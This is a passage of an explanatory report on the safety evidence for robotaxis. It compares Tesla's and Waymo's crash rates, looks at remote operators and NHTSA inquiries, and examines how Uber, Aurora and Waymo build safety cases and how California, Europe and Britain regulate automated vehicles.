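Counting the first three rows gives 3.8 crashes per million miles, almost the same as the rate in the illustration. Adding the next three crashes would double the rate to 7.5, with an interval from 2.8 to 16. Both intervals include the rate of 3.48 that the IIHS found for human drivers in Austin. These narratives are short, Tesla wrote them, and another reader could sort them differently. Still, they show that the claim of a rate four times the human rate was made with much too much confidence.

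The mileage is uncertain as well. Electrek's estimate used paid miles, but robotaxis also drive without passengers, and several of the crashes happened with no passengers on board. If the total left out those empty miles, Tesla's true crash rate was lower than Electrek estimated.

In 8 of the 17 crash narratives, the Tesla hit something that wasn't moving. A remote operator was in control in two of these crashes, and the software was driving in the other six, mostly at low speed. A person would rarely report such collisions to the police, but they suggest that the cars had trouble judging the space around them.

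### Safety monitors and remote drivers

The safety monitors in Tesla's cars may have prevented other crashes, so even if the cars crashed as often as human drivers do, the software might crash more often without the monitors.

Remote staff also complicate the comparison. Waymo's remote staff advise the software, which continues to drive, while Tesla's can also steer, brake and accelerate. Two of the 17 crashes happened after the car had stopped, the safety monitor had asked for help and a remote operator had taken over. One operator drove into the fence at 8 mph, and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

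By November 2026, the newsletter Motorhead had found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. It found none described in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla should count these crashes against its service, because passengers depend on the remote drivers as well as the software. The crashes give little evidence of how well the software drives, except that in at least four of the five it had stopped or couldn't proceed.

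### Driverless miles since January

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". "Notable" has no fixed meaning, and Tesla had reported some crashes of driverless cars. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two from June, both caused by other drivers while the Tesla was stationary. Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would prove little, because at the IIHS's human rate, people would average about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance and would have none about a fifth of the time.

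Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes through September, in nearly 2 million miles, and another 19 with safety monitors on board, for a total of 43. The newsletter says robotaxi crashes rose faster than mileage, because driverless crashes went from three a month in May, June and July to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla's mileage grew roughly fivefold between the July announcement and the end of September, while the cumulative number of driverless crashes grew less than threefold. If both mileage figures count the same kind of driving, the crash rate fell.

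Waymo's filings under the same reporting rules allow a rough comparison. Alvarez counted 46 monthly reports from Waymo for June and another 22 reports, filed in July, of more serious crashes. Waymo was driving nearly 4 million miles a week at the time.

| | Crash reports | Driverless miles | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, through September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 12 |
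| Waymo, around June 2026 | 68 | About 17 million | About 4 |

The 95% interval for Tesla runs from about 8 to 18, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Tesla's cars appear to have hit, or been hit by, other vehicles and objects more often per mile. But most such reports describe minor crashes, many of which other people caused, and the cars were not all driving in the same cities.

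Tesla's record is still too short for a useful comparison of injury rates. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to a hospital. This is probably the crash in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider reported seeking medical care. If that was the only injury crash, Tesla's rate would be about 0.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate in Austin was 0.52 over 21 million rider-only miles through June 2026. The similarity means very little because the interval for Tesla's rate runs from almost zero to 2.8.

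Waymo's own early results in Austin show how misleading a small sample can be. In the IIHS data, two crashes put its crash rate there slightly above that of human drivers. Over its full record in the city, its rate of injury crashes is 84% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes with any airbag deployment is 90% below. Tesla's early results could be just as unrepresentative, making it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

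### The Cybercab and NHTSA's inquiries

In September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, to its Austin service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in about two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news article, reports that four of these happened during driverless operation, at no more than about 5 mph. The two crashes with injuries happened during tests at higher speeds, with a test driver. A crash rate can't be calculated without the Cybercab's mileage, and some of these crashes may also be in Motorhead's count.

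NHTSA has been looking into Tesla's robotaxis since the month they launched. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reported on the agency's first inquiry, which concerned apparent traffic violations when only about a dozen cars were in service.

NHTSA opened an audit on September 3, 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the car meets all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA wants to know how far this certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to a car without ordinary controls. On September 4, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that the agency was in contact with Tesla. The audit concerns whether Tesla certified the car properly,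 so it is not evidence that the Cybercab drives badly.

In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency must still decide whether to grant the petition and open an investigation. Waymo has faced more investigations and recalls, but it has driven more than a hundred times as many driverless miles, so the two companies can't be ranked by number of inquiries either.

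### What each company has disclosed

Tesla needs two columns in this table because it discloses different things about its customers' cars and its robotaxis.

| | Uber ATG | Waymo | Tesla Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | A safety driver; two people per car until late 2017 and again after the crash | Nobody in the car; remote staff advise | The customer | Safety monitors at first; some cars driverless since January 2026; remote staff can drive |
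| Miles disclosed | Occasional totals and California test miles | 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, by city and smaller area | Totals and averages, with some detail by type of road | Occasional totals, sometimes unclear about supervision |
| Crash definition | No consistent public measure | Any injury, airbag deployment, or serious injury or death | Mainly airbags or other restraints deploying, with FSD on in the last five seconds | Federal reporting rules; no published crash rate with a stated definition |
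| Human benchmark | None | Local drivers, weighted toward the places Waymo drives | US average and Teslas driven by hand | None that matches the federal crash reports |
| Raw data available | NTSB records of the fatal crash and a list of earlier incidents | Crash reports, identification numbers and mileage files | Crash reports, nearly all without narratives; no detailed mileage | Crash reports, with the older narratives public since May 2026; no regular mileage data |
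| Outside checks | NTSB investigation | IIHS study, insurance studies done with Swiss Re, federal and state investigations | Federal investigations, court cases, and reanalyses by Goodall and Reuters | NHTSA inquiries and journalists' crash counts |

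## How do companies argue that a car is ready, and what do regulators ask of them?

A company can't measure the crash rate of its driverless cars until they are on the road, so before launch it has to predict how safe they will be, and regulators have to decide whether to accept the prediction. Uber ATG and Waymo both published some of their reasoning, but mostly described goals and methods, without the evidence or thresholds an outsider would need to check that reasoning.

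### Self-assessments that nobody evaluates

For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit a voluntary safety self-assessment that describes how they try to make their automated cars safe. Companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. NHTSA neither approves the documents nor comments on them.

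Uber published its first self-assessment eight months after the Tempe crash. In December 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require one from every company that tests or intends to test automated driving on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate these documents continually and decide whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement".

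The evaluation would have mattered more than the filing, because Uber could have truthfully written before the crash that it banned phones and had a camera in every car. An evaluator would have had to ask how often supervisors watched the video to discover how little protection these measures gave.

NHTSA had adopted neither recommendation by May 2026, when Covington described the self-assessments as still voluntary. The agency has required crash reports since 2021, but companies file them only after a crash.

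In late 2020, NHTSA asked for ideas about a federal framework for automated driving. Waymo proposed that, as a first step, each manufacturer certify its own detailed safety case. Companies would have judged the safety of their own cars, but the proposal would have required much more of them than a self-assessment does.

### What Uber's safety case framework contained

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters, and Waymo's researchers cite the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Columbia. In a safety case, a company has to explain why its activities make the system safe enough, whereas in a self-assessment it can just describe them. Critics can then look for a step where the argument fails.

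Uber announced its safety case on July 16, 2019. Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars* described it as the industry's first and reported that Uber wanted other developers to join in. Uber released a framework of goals that a finished argument would have to meet.

Six days later, Thomas (2019) complained in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, that the framework "doesn't come close to the hard questions". He said Uber had not explained how safe was safe enough, or what evidence would show with very high confidence that its cars had reached that level. He wanted the company to work through one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, in enough detail for readers to judge the method. He also asked why Uber hadn't started from the processes that Airbus, Siemens and Boeing already used.

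The framework was still progress for a company that had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash, and outsiders can hold a company to goals it publishes. But Thomas was right that goals alone couldn't show whether Uber's cars were safe.

Aurora, which later bought ATG, published its own framework. Its top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora breaks this down into smaller claims, one of which is that the company monitors safety by measuring and analyzing safety performance indicators. Aurora deliberately lets engineers choose how to support each claim, and the evidence might include test results, peer reviews or audits. Thomas's objection applies here too, because the claim about indicators doesn't specify what result would stop a launch.

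### Breaking down Waymo's top claim

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews each system before launch and then monitors whether its performance matches the results used to approve it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo turns this work into a safety case.

Waymo's main claim is that its driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. Engineering standards define an unreasonable risk as one that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. A service can therefore meet this standard and still have crashes.

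Waymo divides risk by source. Some hazards come from the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Others come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist, or from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Waymo then sets an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as good enough, for each testing method. The table traces the argument down to the evidence for one method, collision avoidance testing.

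| Step in the argument | What Waymo has to show |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk |
| Source of risk | The car's driving behavior |
| Acceptance criterion | The software does at least as well as a model of an attentive driver in each group of test scenarios |
| Claim | This criterion is a clear way to judge how well the car avoids collisions that other people set in motion |
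| Sub-claim about the criterion | The criterion is reasonable |
| Sub-claim about the evidence | The tests provide credible evidence that the software meets the criterion |
| Evidence | Internal records, listed beside their limitations and the alternatives that Waymo rejected |

Waymo also has to support the sub-claim about its evidence by showing that its engineers ran the tests properly and that the scenarios covered enough of the situations the cars will meet. A thousand tests with cars pulling out of driveways, for example, would reveal little about how Waymo's cars respond to cyclists.

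Even if every step is sound, this branch covers only the dangers that other road users create while Waymo's system is working normally, and its evidence is weaker for the most severe crashes. Waymo needs other methods to show that the car won't create dangers itself and can cope with a broken sensor.

A company writing a safety case will tend to look for evidence in its own favor. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this well-known criticism, made by the engineer Nancy Leveson among others. Waymo takes sensible precautions against this bias. The writers must record the limitations of each argument and explain why they rejected the alternatives. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, though all of them work for Waymo.

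The paper also contains no results. Waymo keeps the evidence in internal records, so outsiders can see how the company builds its argument but not whether the argument succeeds. The researchers point out that a well-made argument doesn't mean the automated driving system is good.

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed employees, and confirmed that the program satisfied an international assurance standard and followed an industry guide to best practice. The audit is useful outside evidence that Waymo manages its safety case properly, but it covered the company's processes and did not determine whether the cars are safe enough.

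### The attentive-driver model

Waymo's collision avoidance tests use a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking toward the danger. Waymo based the model's reaction times on how people respond to surprising behavior in ordinary traffic. NIEON is a stricter comparison than the average human crash rate.

In each scenario, another road user creates a conflict, and engineers compare the software with the model on whether a collision happens and how likely it is to injure someone. They then grade the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum passing score. A hypothetical group of 100 scenarios shows what this grading can hide.

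| | Model avoids the collision | Model collides |
|---|---|---|
| Software avoids the collision | 80 | 12 |
| Software collides | 5 | 3 |

The software has 8 collisions and the model has 15, so the software does better overall. But in 5 scenarios the software hits something an attentive person would have avoided. If all 5 involved children stepping out from behind parked cars, the good overall score would hide a serious fault. Waymo therefore reviews severe scenarios and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists separately.

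A model of an attentive driver can also help assess a single real crash. Waymo estimates that such a driver, starting from the same speed, would have hit the child in Santa Monica with more than five times as much energy as the company's car did.

### Fatal crashes re-run in simulation

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. This is the less surprising result, since software that obeys traffic laws won't repeat a crash that a driver caused by breaking them. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes, which is more informative because it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

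Neither percentage is a fair comparison with human drivers, though, because the researchers could reconstruct only fatal crashes that had happened. This excluded drivers who faced the same dangers and braked in time. An attentive-driver model is a better baseline because researchers can test it and the software in the same situation.

All such simulations rest on assumptions. Researchers have to infer the original speeds and positions from the evidence left after a crash. They also have to assume that the simulated sensors detect what real ones would. When Volvo simulated the Tempe crash, for example, it assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. And if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the other driver might react differently, so researchers have to decide how that driver would behave.

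Favarò and colleagues describe a United Nations working group's proposal for assessing whether a company's simulation tools are credible. The proposal was still under revision in 2023.

Waymo also uses simulation to predict crash rates before a release. It combines real collisions and near misses from earlier driving with simulations of what could have happened instead. After launch, the crash data on its Safety Impact page provide what Waymo calls "retrospective validation". The validation would be more convincing if Waymo published its predictions for each release in advance. Readers could then compare a prediction with the actual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

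### How Waymo approves new software

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo considers before it approves a release, including cybersecurity, predicted crash rates and the handling of known software bugs. Several of the criteria cover problems that Waymo's cars have had since the paper appeared in May 2025.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What happened later |
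|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and predicted rates of violations | Cars drove past stopped school buses from September 2025 |
| Impeded progress | Predicted rates of improper stops and stranded cars, and the delays they cause | Cars blocked intersections during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025 |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | A car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 |
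| Field safety | Monitoring after launch, with the option of suspending service | Waymo paused freeway driving twice in 2026 |

These events show that a release can pass a review with a relevant criterion and still break an important traffic law. They don't prove that the approval process is bad, since no process catches every fault and Waymo's injury-crash rate is low. Outsiders can't tell why the review missed the school bus fault. Waymo's target may have been too lenient, or its scenarios may not have included a car waiting for a school bus in the way that triggered the fault.

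The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Waymo (2025) likewise notes that companies haven't agreed on how to build the case for readiness. An agreed minimum would be useful, but Waymo could publish the targets it already uses without one.

Approval has three levels. The expert responsible for each testing method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders considers all the reports and makes a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets before the review begins, then decides. No criterion takes priority over the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release.

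The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding some kinds of weather, introducing the software gradually, capping the total mileage or allowing more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that nobody has found. If a release caused one serious crash every 5 million miles on average, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have one about every nine days. With a cap of 1 million total miles, the chance of any such crash would be about 18%.

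A gradual launch helps catch a fault only if the fault appears early. The release with the school-bus fault had reached most of the fleet before the first known violation. Cars encounter school buses only on certain days and at certain hours, so a short trial could easily miss such a fault.

### What Tesla has submitted

Tesla's dossier for European regulators serves a similar purpose to a safety case, because the company had to persuade an authority before customers there could use FSD (Supervised). But the dossier covers a system that a person supervises, and Tesla's federal certification of the Cybercab mostly covers the vehicle's equipment. Neither is an argument that Tesla's Austin robotaxis were ready to run without safety monitors.

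### Federal rules for the car, but not yet for its driving

A company doesn't need NHTSA's approval of its driving software before launching a robotaxi service. It must either certify that its vehicles meet the federal standards or get an exemption, and it must report defects.

The exemption matters for cars without ordinary controls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in summer 2026, while Tesla certified the Cybercab without one. Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Elon Musk, quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA. She thinks the agency's inquiry into the Cybercab probably shows that it is "super frustrated with Tesla". She also thinks NHTSA had made clear through the Zoox case that it expected developers to seek an exemption. The agency hasn't said that Tesla broke the rules.

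The dispute may become less important, because in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). That is reasonable for a car nobody can drive by hand, but it would remove an equipment rule without adding a test of whether the software brakes when it should. The administration's separate plan for rules on how autonomous vehicles behave, which Claims Journal reported in July, could fill that gap.

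The federal government has mostly relied on persuasion. In July, the Department of Transportation told developers that an autonomous vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", Law360 reported.

### California requires a safety case

California's rules of April 2026 go much further. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry the public in driverless cars. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary passenger cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

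The 50,000-mile requirement can't establish that a car is safe. Human drivers would average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. A driverless fleet with the same rate would have about an 83% chance of completing the stage without an injury crash. Driving that far can reveal frequent problems, such as cars getting stuck, but evidence about rarer dangers has to come from other sources.

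That makes the safety case the more important requirement. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the rules, requires a company to describe its evidence on five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns failures such as a broken sensor
- safety of the intended function, which concerns dangers that arise even when nothing is broken
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
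- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The company must also submit its collision reports and records of hard braking from the previous year and, for driverless cars, a summary of the times they got stuck. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. This is close to what the NTSB asked NHTSA to do after Tempe, but it applies in only one state.

The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it finds that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this term, so the department has a lot of discretion and could hold two companies to different standards. A fixed numerical limit would be more predictable, but a company could meet it with a good average while its cars still drove past stopped school buses.

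Even after approval, a company needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles to change certain conditions of its service, such as the days of operation. The DMV can also restrict an approved fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. It used these powers in November 2026 to bar Waymo from driverless freeway service.

Other provisions cover problems that crash rates don't measure. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

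During the rulemaking, companies objected that California's safety case requirement was broader than the industry's own definition, a complaint the DMV rejected. Some also worried about showing confidential material to outside reviewers, which the DMV promised to address through confidentiality agreements. The rules also face opponents with different aims. The California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to sue, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or otherwise block the rules. Covington says federal law may override some of the design requirements, such as a visible signal that the automated system is on.

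### Europe and Britain

European rules use the same basic idea as Waymo and California. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving performance as the baseline.

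The EU regulation ties the comparison to the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The review found no such link in the UN regulation and called this a minor weakness. It could matter, because a regulator might then compare a system used mainly on easy roads with people driving on all roads, as Tesla did with Autopilot. The review also found it unclear how regulators should handle concerns that go beyond accident statistics.

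Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding standard. It requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorized self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes wouldn't directly show that its cars meet this standard, because the human drivers in its benchmark include careless and drunk ones. A comparison with a model of an attentive driver would be closer to the Act's standard.

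### Interest from AI ethics

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which studies artificial intelligence more generally, also summarized the 2023 paper on Waymo's safety case. The summary emphasizes that autonomous vehicles have no agreed benchmark and that, according to experts and safety advocates, a single number can't capture the safety of such complex systems. It presents the safety case as the paper's answer to that problem.

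A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. Waymo can specify the car, the city, the weather and the size of the fleet. Anyone who makes a safety case for another kind of AI will also have to decide what it covers, which is harder for software that people can use for almost anything.
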